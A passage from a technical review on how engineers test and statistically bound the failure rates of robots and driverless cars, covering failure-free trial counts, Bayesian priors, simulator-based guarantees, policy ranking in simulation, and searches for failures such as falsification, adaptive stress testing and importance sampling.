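| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detection) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the failure-free bound to miles instead of trials. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving before cars go on sale cannot establish their safety in terms of deaths. They thought comparing crash rates might be possible, though it could take years.

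The required distance depends heavily on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. By the same formula, a fleet that halved the human injury rate would need to drive roughly 16 million miles to show it, a tenth of the distance needed to show a 20% improvement. Showing that it had halved the death rate would take more than a billion miles.

### What the count assumes

All these calculations treat each trial, hour or mile as an independent test under the conditions of use, but real tests often don't meet this standard.

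If a robot makes 3,000 grasps without failure, 100 with each of 30 objects, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the object, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability for new objects is about 10%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would give. Similarly, a walking policy that issues 50 commands a second issues 180,000 in an hour, but these aren't independent trials, because each command depends on the last and a fall develops over many of them. Salako and Muhammad (2026) make the same point in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* about successive decisions by a car's safety monitor, where they consider independence an approximation at best.

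An unrepresentative mix of test conditions causes even larger errors when the claimed failure rate is very low. Suppose one lift in 1,000 takes place on a wet patch of floor, where the robot always falls. In a dry test hall, the robot could complete a million lifts without a failure, which would support a claim of three failures in a million. In use, it would fail more than 300 times as often as claimed. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of ordinary software also varies from site to site, and that nobody knows how to measure the "stress" of an environment well enough to convert one site's figure into another's.

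Observers must also notice every failure. If they disagree about 2% of runs, as in the Toyota study, their scores cannot support a claim of 99.9% reliability, because scoring errors could outnumber the actual failures. Logs may also lack detail, such as recording that the safety monitor made a mistake but not whether it stopped the machine needlessly or failed to stop it for a person. Salako and Muhammad show that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

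### Why retraining weakens the old count

The bound applies to one policy. If an engineer changes the policy after 2,000 successful grasps, the next 995 belong to a different one.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a small repair to ordinary software can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse than the old one it could be. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure. With ordinary software, an engineer can at least list the lines that changed and argue that the rest behave as before. But training usually adjusts a large share of a network's parameters together. An update meant to improve the grip on wet boxes can therefore also alter how the arm moves when someone reaches across the belt, and nobody can tell from the parameters whether it has. For this reason, *Safety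 Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that using test data from earlier versions of learned components is probably infeasible.

Frequent updates limit how low a failure rate operating hours can demonstrate. A fleet of 100 robots that runs day and night with a new policy each week gathers 16,800 hours per version. Even with no failures, those hours support a rate no better than one failure in 5,600 hours. To demonstrate one failure in a million hours before the next update, the operator would need nearly 18,000 robots.

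Discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful if there is good reason to think the new situation is no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of it an assessor can keep. The paper's example is an unchanged driverless car that moves from winter to summer conditions in the same city. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. On those assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Beyond a certain point, further winter driving adds almost nothing, because the assessor is still unsure whether summer is more dangerous.

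An exchange rate of about eight to one is useful, but it comes from a change in the weather. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also count retraining as a change of context, but they leave software updates to future work. The assessor of a retrained robot policy would have to justify the 90% in some other way. That is hard because two training runs with identical settings can produce hand-control policies of quite different quality, as Handa and colleagues found with *DeXtreme*.

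### Modest targets are testable

Some engineers think pessimism about reliability testing has gone too far. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that many useful targets are within reach. For 99% confidence that its failure probability is below one in a million, a program must pass 4.61 million tests without a failure. Ashmore's test system at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so one core could run them all in about four hours. Even a rough estimate can show engineers which part of a system to improve first.

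In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and agreed that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible. They said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, though others often quote one. With long automated tests, they wrote, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment and automatic scoring are correct.

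The reliability target for a component can be modest because a good design doesn't rely on that component alone. The software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had a target of one failure per 1,000 demands (Littlewood, 2000, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*). About 3,000 failure-free demands would support that target with 95% confidence. The station's overall protection had to be far more reliable, so it could not depend on this software alone.

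Ashmore's argument works best for software that responds to separate requests and that a computer can test quickly. For software that runs continuously, as a robot's policy does, he puts the requirement at 4.61 million hours instead of 4.61 million tests, which he says stretches plausibility. A physical grasp also takes as long in the laboratory as in the warehouse. Still, 2,995 grasps at one a minute take only about 50 hours. Few laboratories run such a test, but a company could do it in a few weeks with one sturdy robot, and faster with several.

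### How prior evidence can shorten the test

Engineers usually know something about a robot before trials begin. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use this knowledge without claiming more. Ordinary Bayesian methods need a complete prior distribution, and its shape heavily affects the result when a test produces no failures. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for much less, such as a statement of 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. They then use the prior distribution that fits this statement and gives the least confidence after the test.

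Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence that the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $p$ be the larger value the test has to rule out. For $n$ trials without a failure, the lowest confidence that fits the statement is

$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

This worst case places all the favourable belief exactly at $\varepsilon$ and all the doubt just above $p$, where a bad policy is most likely to pass the test by luck. The table applies the formula to a claim of 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence, for an assessor who hopes the true reliability is at least 99.99%.

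| Prior confidence in 99.99% | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

The ordinary bound requires 2,995 trials, so a strong prior removes the need for most of them, while a weak one removes none. Bayesian confidence also differs in meaning from the ordinary kind, because it is the probability that the claim is true, given the assessor's beliefs. For the safety function with a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, 90% prior confidence in a rate ten times lower would cut the test from 3 million hours to about 830,000. A hundred robots could complete that in a little under a year.

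The reduction in trials is justified only if the 90% prior confidence is. An assessor who started with 95% confidence would need no trials at all. The 90% could come from the developer's track record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all $m$ earlier products succeeded, an observer with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability $(m+1)/(m+2)$, which is 90% when $m$ is eight. But each of the eight products would need its own proof that it had reached 99.99% reliability, which takes about 30,000 failure-free trials, and the new robot would have to be similar to them.

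Zhao and colleagues suggest a more promising source of confidence, a simple safety subsystem that contains no machine learning and that engineers can check by conventional methods. There are weaker grounds for confidence in the learned part. An assessor may hope that a short protection program has no faults, but *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules this out for driving software, which relies on imperfect machine learning. The same reasoning applies to a robot's walking or grasping policy, which is also learned.

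### What driverless fleets have shown

Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. By 2020, Waymo, which took over Google's project, had passed 20 million, according to Zhao and colleagues. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, published a peer-reviewed study comparing 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel with human benchmarks. Waymo's cars had lower rates of crashes involving any reported injury, an inflated airbag, or a suspected serious injury or worse.

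Experience on the road has therefore overtaken the most pessimistic reading of the RAND study, at least for injuries. Deaths are a different matter. At the human rates in that study, 56.7 million miles would produce about 44 reported injuries but only 0.6 deaths. Drivers no safer than average would have a better than even chance of covering that distance without a death, so a clean record would show very little. (Those rates are national averages for 2013, and the cars drive mainly in a few cities, so the expected numbers are rough.)

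The fleet's record also combines many versions of the software. It is good evidence of how safely the company has operated its cars over the period, but weaker evidence of how safe the latest version is, unless each update is at least as safe as the one before.

Waymo's evidence came from public service on a scale no humanoid in the studies above has approached. It also depended on records of human crashes for comparison. A warehouse owner who wants a similar comparison would first have to know how often people doing the same work drop a box or injure a colleague.

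## Simulated trials and statistical guarantees

A simulator can produce far more trials than any laboratory. Rudin and colleagues simulated about 819 hours of walking in under 20 minutes on a graphics processor. At that pace, simulating the 30,000 hours without a drop that the box-lifting robot needs would take about 12 hours, although a scene with boxes and people would run more slowly.

Running more simulated trials gives a more precise estimate of a policy's performance in simulation, but it cannot show how far that differs from performance on the real robot. All four block-turning policies that Akkaya and colleagues tested reached the maximum median score in simulation, but their medians on the real hand ranged from 1 to 42.

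The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in a simulator and how it behaves on the physical robot. Training only needs to produce a policy that tolerates the gap, which domain randomization can often do. Anyone who uses simulated results as evidence also needs to know how large the gap is, which requires measurements on real equipment.

### Bounds from simulated runs

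Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, treat a simulator as a random number generator. Each run produces one number, called its cost, such as the peak force on a box, or 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Their bounds use only these numbers, so the same formulas apply to a gripper and a humanoid, and nobody has to write down the equations of contact.

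The table applies the bounds to the peak force in simulated lifts, with 95% confidence.

| Quantity | Meaning for the box-lifting robot | Simulated lifts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | Share of lifts that exceed a set force | 299 without a failure, to show less than 1% |
| Value at risk | The force that 99% of lifts stay within | At least 299 |
| Expected cost | Average peak force | A few, but the bound is loose without thousands |
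| Conditional value at risk | Average peak force in the worst 1% of lifts | More than about 15,000 |

The value-at-risk bound works much like the failure-free bound. With 299 lifts, the engineer takes the largest force as the bound. It is too low only if the forces in all 299 lifts stayed below the true 99% level, and the chance of that is $0.99^{299}$, just under 5%.

To bound the expected cost, the method replaces the costs of a small share $\varepsilon$ of the runs, those with the lowest costs, with the highest possible cost, then averages the costs of all the runs. For $n$ runs and a permitted risk of error $\delta$, the share is $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$, the same margin as in the standard bound on graded scores.

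With 100 runs and a 5% risk, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.12. If costs range from 0 to 1 and every run cost 0, the bound on the average cost would be about 0.12. With 10,000 runs, it would be about 0.012.

The bound on the worst 1% uses the same replacement but averages only the worst 1% of the adjusted runs. With fewer than about 15,000 runs, $\varepsilon$ is more than 1%, so these are all assumed worst cases and the bound is just the assumed worst-case value. Few laboratories could run 15,000 real lifts, but simulating that many is easy.

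For both averages, the engineer must know the highest possible cost in advance, because an accident too rare to appear in the runs could otherwise raise the true average by any amount.

Vincent and colleagues checked the bounds on three simple simulated creatures. They calculated each bound from 100 runs, allowed a 20% risk that it would be wrong, and repeated the process 1,000 times. Each bound held at least 80% of the time. This confirms the mathematics, but it does not test a simulator against reality, because the true values came from the same simulator.

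### Allowing for a wrong simulator

The bounds assume that the simulator reproduces the real robot's behaviour exactly, including its randomness. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that this never quite holds, so they also derive bounds that allow for a stated gap, $\alpha$. If the real failure probability is at most $\alpha$ higher than the simulated one, the limit on the real failure probability is

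$$\bar q_{\text{real}}=\bar q_{\text{sim}}+\alpha$$

Here $\bar q_{\text{sim}}$ is the ordinary limit from the simulated runs. Suppose the box-lifting robot completes a million simulated lifts without a drop, and its makers believe the gap is at most one percentage point. The limit is 0.0003% in the simulator and 1.0003% for the real robot. More simulated lifts cannot bring the real robot's limit below 1%.

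Real trials can measure $\alpha$, but the failure-free bound applies to them too. If the simulated robot almost never fails, it takes about 30,000 real lifts without a failure to show that the real robot's failure rate exceeds the simulated one's by at most 1 in 10,000. Those lifts would establish the robot's reliability with almost no need for the simulator. Engineers can instead use separate measurements of the motors, friction and sensors to argue that the gap between the simulated and real robots is small. The strength of the reliability claim then depends on that argument, however many simulated runs they do.

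### Choosing the best of several policies

Developers often simulate several policies and keep the one with the best result. A statistical bound on that policy's performance is then too optimistic, because the policy may have scored best partly by luck.

Vincent and colleagues illustrate this with 100 identical policies, each with its own simulated runs and its own bound. The bounds differ only by chance, so the lowest one is likely to be wrong. If each of $m$ bounds holds with probability $1-\delta$, the lowest may hold with a probability of only $(1-\delta)^m$. To keep the overall risk at $\delta$, each bound must use a smaller risk:

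$$\bar\delta = 1-(1-\delta)^{1/m}$$

They tested this correction on a simulated Shadow Hand with 20 degrees of freedom, which had to flip an egg whose density and friction varied between runs. The 20 candidates were fixed sequences of 100 commands, without sensor feedback or a neural network. Each candidate had 30 runs, and the bound was a cost that 70% of runs should not exceed, with a permitted risk of 20%.

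With 20 candidates, the formula reduces the risk for each bound from 20% to 1.1%. Over 500 repetitions, the corrected bound for the chosen plan met the 80% target, but the uncorrected bound did not. The experiment shows that the correction matters for a complicated hand, but it provides no evidence about a learned policy or a physical hand.

The correction is practical in simulation. If a developer picks the best of 20 saved versions of a policy and wants 95% confidence, the correction roughly doubles the number of failure-free runs each version needs. The developer can also choose a winner from one set of runs and then test only that policy on a fresh set, which requires no correction.

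### PAC-Bayes guarantees for new environments

Training is a much larger search of the same kind, and the selected policy may score well because of the particular environments used. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) uses the training environments themselves to bound the average cost in new environments. An environment here is anything outside the robot that affects the result, such as a set of obstacles or an object to grasp. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

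Before training, the engineer gives every candidate policy a weight, and together these weights form the distribution $P_0$. Training changes them to a new distribution, $P$, from which the robot draws a policy at random. For $N$ training environments, costs between 0 and 1 and a permitted risk of error $\delta$, the bound is

$$C_{\text{new}}(P)\le C_{\text{train}}(P)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}$$

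$C_{\text{train}}$ is the average cost in the training environments, and $C_{\text{new}}$ is the expected cost in new ones. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) term measures how much training has changed the weights on the policies. It is zero if the weights stay the same, and $\ln 50$, or about 3.9, if training starts with equal weights on 50 policies and ends with all the weight on one.

Suppose a vehicle collides in 8% of 1,000 training environments, the KL term is 2 and the permitted risk is 1%. The logarithm is 8.75, so the square root is $\sqrt{10.75/2000}=0.073$. The bound on the collision rate in new environments is therefore 8% + 7.3% = 15.3%. Majumdar and colleagues use this formula for training and a tighter version for the final guarantee. With the same invented numbers, the tighter version gives 12.6%.

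Their own example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that steers between 20 to 40 cylinders using 20 distance readings. With 50 candidate steering rules and a 1% risk, they obtained these results:

| Training environments | Guaranteed limit on collisions | Estimate from 100,000 environments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

An ordinary test in 1,000 fresh environments would give a limit of about 11%, slightly better than 12.1%. The advantage of PAC-Bayes is that it needs no fresh environments. This matters little when a program can generate another obstacle course instantly, but more when someone has to scan each object by hand.

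The method also guaranteed that a small drone would avoid collisions in at least 88.6% of new environments on average, after training in 1,000 simulated ones. In a netted area, the real drone, using a simulated depth sensor, succeeded in 18 of 20 flights (95% Clopper-Pearson interval, 68% to 99%). The flights are consistent with the guarantee but too few to confirm it.

Majumdar and colleagues trained a neural network to grasp objects with a simulated arm. With 2,000 training objects, the guaranteed success rate was 70.6%. The network chose only a position on the table and a wrist angle, and the gripper then closed and lifted in a fixed way. Controlling the 16 joints of a robot hand many times a second is much harder.

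All these guarantees require new environments to come from the same distribution as the training ones. If a warehouse switches to a supplier whose boxes are more slippery, the guarantee no longer applies. Majumdar and colleagues offer a version that allows a limited change in the distribution. They tested it by making the obstacles larger on average. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3%, compared with 93% for the ordinary guarantee on the original distribution. The estimated true rate with larger obstacles was 91.8%.

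The researchers could calculate the size of that change because they had defined both distributions. A warehouse owner would have to estimate it, as the makers of the box-lifting robot had to estimate $\alpha$.

### How well simulators rank policies

A simulator may show which policy is better even if it predicts success rates poorly. To make such comparisons, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that copy existing laboratory setups for two kinds of robot arm. They compared the simulated and real results of policies trained on real recordings.

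They reduced the gap in movement by replaying recorded commands in the simulator and adjusting the stiffness and damping of the joints until the simulated gripper followed the real path. To reduce the gap in appearance, they placed a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

They measured ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation. If the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order, the violation $V_{ij}$ is the difference between their real success rates. If the order is right, it is zero. The measure takes each policy's worst violation and averages over the $N$ policies:

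$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j V_{ij}$$

Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 70% and 30% of the time in reality. A simulator that swaps the top two scores $(0.1+0.1+0)/3=0.07$. One that swaps the bottom two scores $(0+0.4+0.4)/3=0.27$, which is worse because it could lead a developer to choose a much less successful policy. A simulator that halves every success rate gets the best possible score, zero, because it still ranks the policies correctly.

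The table gives averages over three tasks for six policies on one of the robots. A correlation of 1 would mean that simulated and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line.

| Predictor of real performance | Rank violation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Error in reproducing held-out demonstrations | 0.375 | 0.308 |
| SIMPLER with randomized appearance | 0.143 | 0.778 |
| SIMPLER with matched appearance | 0.056 | 0.924 |

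The poor result in the first row matters because developers often select a network by its error on held-out data. For these robot policies, that error predicted success poorly.

SIMPLER also predicted an effect that nobody had yet tested on the real robot. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the arm. Its success rate rose from zero with the original colours to 29.3% with one of the corrected sets. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive. Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and found the same difference between the two policies.

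The evidence for good rankings is encouraging, but it comes from only six policies. Three of them were versions of one network saved at different stages, including the very start of training, and a simulator should easily rank the earliest version below a finished policy. On the drawer task the correlation was 0.942, but the small sample gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.55 to 0.99.

Simulated success rates could differ from real ones even when the policy rankings matched. In a test of three policies on drawers, the simulated and real rates still differed by 13.6 percentage points on average after all the visual corrections. Correcting only some of the visuals could make the ranking worse. With a real background and a corrected drawer but an uncorrected arm, the rank violation rose from 0.087 to 0.142, and it fell to 0.050 when everything was corrected.

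Li and colleagues say they aim to give developers a quick signal of whether a change is an improvement, not to replace real trials. Their results support that use. But a gap of 13.6 points would be far too large for a claim of one failure in 10,000 lifts.

*H2RBench* (2026), a later benchmark for transferring skills from humans to robots, still uses their rank violation measure, alongside two correlations calculated over 16 pairs of method and task. Pooling tasks can make a correlation higher than the ranking of policies justifies, because an easy task may be easy in both settings whichever policy attempts it. The rank violation helps here because it compares methods within each task.

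### When the gap differs between policies

Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) found in *AutoEval* that the gap between simulated and real success rates is larger for some policies than for others. Developers therefore can't correct for it by adjusting every policy's score by the same amount, and the simulated and real rankings can disagree. Suppose two policies succeed 70% and 50% of the time on real robots, but unrealistic colours in the simulated images confuse only the better one and cut its simulated success rate to 30%. A developer who relied on the simulator would discard the better policy.

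Zhou and colleagues trace such gaps to several causes. Contact and friction are hard to model, and cloth and liquids are harder still. Even a perfect model would need friction values and motor delays that nobody can measure exactly. Real cameras and other sensors also add noise and delays.

Their alternative is to make real trials cheaper by letting the robot run its own tests:

1. The robot attempts the task.
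2. A vision-language model, trained further on about 1,000 images of the scene, judges whether it succeeded.
3. A separate policy, trained on about 100 demonstrations, puts the objects back.
4. If repeated resets fail or the robot develops a fault, the system calls a person.

One such station can run about 500 trials in 24 hours and needs human help about three times in that period. At that pace, the 2,995 failure-free grasps that support a claim of 99.9% reliability would take about six days. The automatic judge would also have to be accurate, because missing one failure in ten would make the robot look more reliable than it is. The tasks so far have been simple and suited to a small arm, such as opening a drawer or moving cloth. A robot hand that needs repairs after 15 trials could not sustain that pace.

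### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

A laboratory can also combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. They run the policy on $n$ objects both in reality and in simulation, and on $N$ more objects in simulation only. If $Y_i$ is the real score for object $i$ and $f_i$ is the simulated one, the estimate of the real average is

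$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

The estimate is the simulated average plus the average error in the paired trials. If the simulator always underestimates performance by the same amount, this correction removes the error.

In one experiment, a robot arm had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested it with other toy kitchen items. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The average real score for 60 objects was 0.246, and the simulated score for the same objects was 0.188, so the correction was 0.058. For 700 further objects, the simulated average was 0.174. The average over all 760 was 0.175, which gives

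$$\hat\mu = 0.175+0.058=0.233$$

SureSim also calculates a confidence interval that is valid for a limited number of trials. Its 90% intervals averaged 0.160 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. Real trials alone would have needed a larger sample to match this precision, so SureSim saved over 25% of the hardware work.

The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts which trials go well. With unlimited simulation, the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences $Y-f$. Their variance is

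$$\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)=\mathrm{Var}(Y)+\mathrm{Var}(f)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)$$

Simulation can help only if this is smaller than $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, which requires the covariance to be more than half of $\mathrm{Var}(f)$. The table illustrates this condition. Its last two rows concern $\pi_0$, a vision-language-action model that the researchers trained further to put objects in a box.

| Policy and test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Hardware trials saved |
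|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, other objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| $\pi_0$, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| $\pi_0$, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last test, the simulator's average (0.93) was quite close to the real one (0.98). The saving still vanished, because the policy rarely failed and the simulator could not predict when it would.

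The same problem would arise for any very reliable robot. Suppose the real robot and the simulated one each fail once in 1,000 lifts, but on unrelated lifts. The simulator has exactly the right failure rate, yet the variance of the differences between real and simulated results is twice that of the real results. To reduce hardware testing, the simulator would have to fail on largely the same lifts as the robot. SureSim is therefore more useful for measuring a mediocre success rate than for demonstrating a very low failure rate.

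The method also assumes that the paired objects and the additional ones come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues paired about 120 toy items with simulated copies, but they took the additional objects from a digital library and removed those unlike the real items. In the test with four starting positions, $\pi_0$ averaged 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.77 on the library objects. The library objects may therefore have been harder, and the confidence interval does not account for that difference.

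### Learned video models as simulators

Building a simulated scene takes skilled work, and some groups are trying to replace hand-built scenes with a neural network. An action-conditioned video model, one kind of world model, generates video of what might happen next from camera images and a robot's commands. The policy receives the generated images as if they came from a camera and responds with its next commands. An engineer can set up a new scene from a photograph or a written description, without specifying the shape and weight of every object.

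Badithela and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the robot company 1X, which uses a video model, among the evidence that simulated rankings can agree well with real ones. They also warn that these models can hallucinate and that reproducing real dynamics remains a major challenge. They leave it to future work to measure how closely individual trials in a video model match real ones.

Errors in a video model can be hard to detect because the pictures may look convincing. For example, a generated box might stay in the gripper when a real one would slip, and the trial would count as a success. An engineer can check and change the friction value in a conventional simulator, but a video model usually has no separate setting for friction, so the engineer has to infer the error from its output.

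Vincent and colleagues note that their bounds also cover learned simulators, but they still assume that the simulator is accurate, which is harder to defend for a model that can generate physically impossible motion. SureSim's formula needs only paired real and simulated scores, so a laboratory could use it with a video model and check whether the variance of the differences is small enough to reduce the number of real trials needed. Rare accidents would be particularly difficult to predict, because the ordinary robot recordings used to train a model would contain few examples of them.

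## Searching for failures on purpose

A policy that fails once in 100,000 runs on average has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 random runs without a failure. Most of those runs repeat easy situations and don't test the rare one in which the policy fails. Researchers can instead use a program to search for the conditions that make the robot fail.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur. The methods below set the conditions, run a simulator and record what happens, without needing access to the policy's equations.

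### Falsification

Falsification is a search for one counterexample to a requirement. A pass-or-fail result gives the search little guidance, because a run that nearly violated the requirement scores the same as one that never came close. Manganaris and colleagues describe a form of temporal logic for measured quantities that also gives each run a number, positive if the run satisfied the requirement and negative if it violated it. A falsification program uses this number as a safety margin and searches for runs that make it as small as possible.

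The box-lifting robot's hands must never move faster than 0.25 metres a second while a person is within one metre. If $d(t)$ is the person's distance and $v(t)$ is the speed of the faster hand, the margin is

$$\rho=\min_t\,\max\big(d(t)-1,\;\;0.25-v(t)\big)$$

The robot obeys the rule if the person is far enough away or the hand is slow enough, so the formula takes the larger of the two values. The minimum then picks out the worst moment of the run. (Engineers would normally rescale the two values, since one is a distance and the other a speed.)

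Suppose that at the worst moment of one run the person is 0.8 metres away and the hand moves at 0.20 metres a second, which leaves a margin of 0.05. In the next run, the simulated person reaches across the belt slightly earlier, the hand speeds up to 0.24, and the margin falls to 0.01. Because the margin fell, the program makes the person reach even earlier. The hand then moves at 0.31 and the margin is −0.06, so this run is a counterexample.

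*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists genetic algorithms, tree search and reinforcement learning among the ways to run such a search. Any of them can get stuck where every small change increases the margin, even though a larger change would cause a failure.

### Adaptive stress testing

A falsification program may return a failure that requires a very unlikely chain of events. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a search for the most likely failure instead. It uses reinforcement learning to control the disturbances rather than the robot. At each step, the learner might choose a push, a sensor error or a movement by someone nearby.

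The learner's reward for each disturbance is usually the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances earn lower rewards. If the run ends without a failure, the learner also receives a penalty equal to how far the run was from failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes this penalty and notes that the reward for the failure itself is generally zero.

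Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose a humanoid falls after either one hard push, which has a probability of one in 1,000, or three independent slips, which each have a probability of one in 20. The three slips together have a probability of one in 8,000. Using natural logarithms, the push scores −6.9 and the slips score −9.0, so training steers the learner toward the push.

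Engineers first used adaptive stress testing on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the search tended to produce accidents that no driver could have avoided and kept finding the same types of failure. Adding knowledge about driving to the search produced a more varied set of failures.

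### Importance sampling

Finding a failure does not show how often it would happen in use, because the search chose the conditions. Importance sampling corrects for that choice. The engineer makes dangerous conditions more common in the test, then gives each run a weight that compensates:

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the conditions of run $i$, $p(x_i)$ is their probability in use, and $q(x_i)$ is their probability in the test. The outcome $c_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

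Suppose one box in 1,000 is wet, and the robot drops 1% of wet boxes but never a dry one. Its failure probability is one in 100,000. An engineer simulates 10,000 lifts and makes half the boxes wet, so each wet lift has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 50 of the 5,000 wet lifts fail, which gives

$$\hat P=\frac{50\times0.002}{10{,}000}=0.00001$$

The standard error of this estimate is about 14% of its value. Random testing would need five million lifts to achieve the same precision.

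Suppose the robot also drops one dry box in 50,000, for a reason nobody suspects. The true failure probability is then three in 100,000. The 5,000 dry lifts have a 90% chance of missing this fault, which would leave the estimate at about one in 100,000. If one dry lift does fail, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to 21 in 100,000. The method is correct on average over many tests, but almost any single test of this size would give a poor estimate. A test with only wet boxes would never reveal the fault.

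*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) shows that the estimate is most precise when $q(x)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{f(x)}\,p(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the probability of failure in conditions $x$. For the robot with both faults, only about 2% of the test boxes should be wet, and importance sampling would save only about 30% of the runs that random testing needs. It saves the most when failures are concentrated in a few conditions that the engineer can identify.

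### Learning from weaker agents

Engineers seldom know $f(x)$, and they can't measure it directly for a good policy because failures are too rare. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict failures using data from earlier versions of the same policy in training, which failed far more often. To find a failure, their program draws many random starting conditions, runs the finished policy on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats the process.

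They tried this early method on two simulated tasks. A humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom had to stay standing from a random initial pose, and a car had to avoid the walls of a randomly generated track. The first two rows of the table give medians for five trained agents on each task.

| Runs needed | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 33 | 5 |
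| To estimate the failure rate, random testing | 510,000 | 11,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 15,000 | 750 |

In the last two rows, the estimate must be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Estimating the rate takes far more runs than finding one failure because the test has to sample every kind of failure, including those with a low predicted risk.

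For the humanoid, the predictor cut the average time to find a failure from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which is more runs than the policy's entire training used.

The researchers also compared 50 saved versions of the humanoid policy. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36. With the predictor, the researchers could select a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

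The method relies on the finished policy failing in much the same ways as its weaker predecessors. If training removes the old faults but introduces a new kind, the predictor might rate dangerous conditions as safe. Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates by running up to 20 million random simulations, but nobody could run that many trials on a physical robot.

### Making a robust walking policy fall

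Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a second network, the adversary, to make ANYmal fall. Their main target was the type of policy that Miki and colleagues had used on the Etzel hiking loop, where the robot did not fall once. The adversary could change three things:

- the commanded velocity, by up to 0.5 metres a second in each horizontal direction and 0.5 radians a second in turning;
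- the robot's readings of its own orientation, by up to 3° about each axis;
- the forces on its feet, by up to 15 newtons along each axis, in simulation only.

The adversary could change each disturbance by at most a tenth of its maximum in each 0.02-second step. The researchers also penalized abrupt changes during training, because an unrestricted adversary jumped between extremes, unlike real sensor errors.

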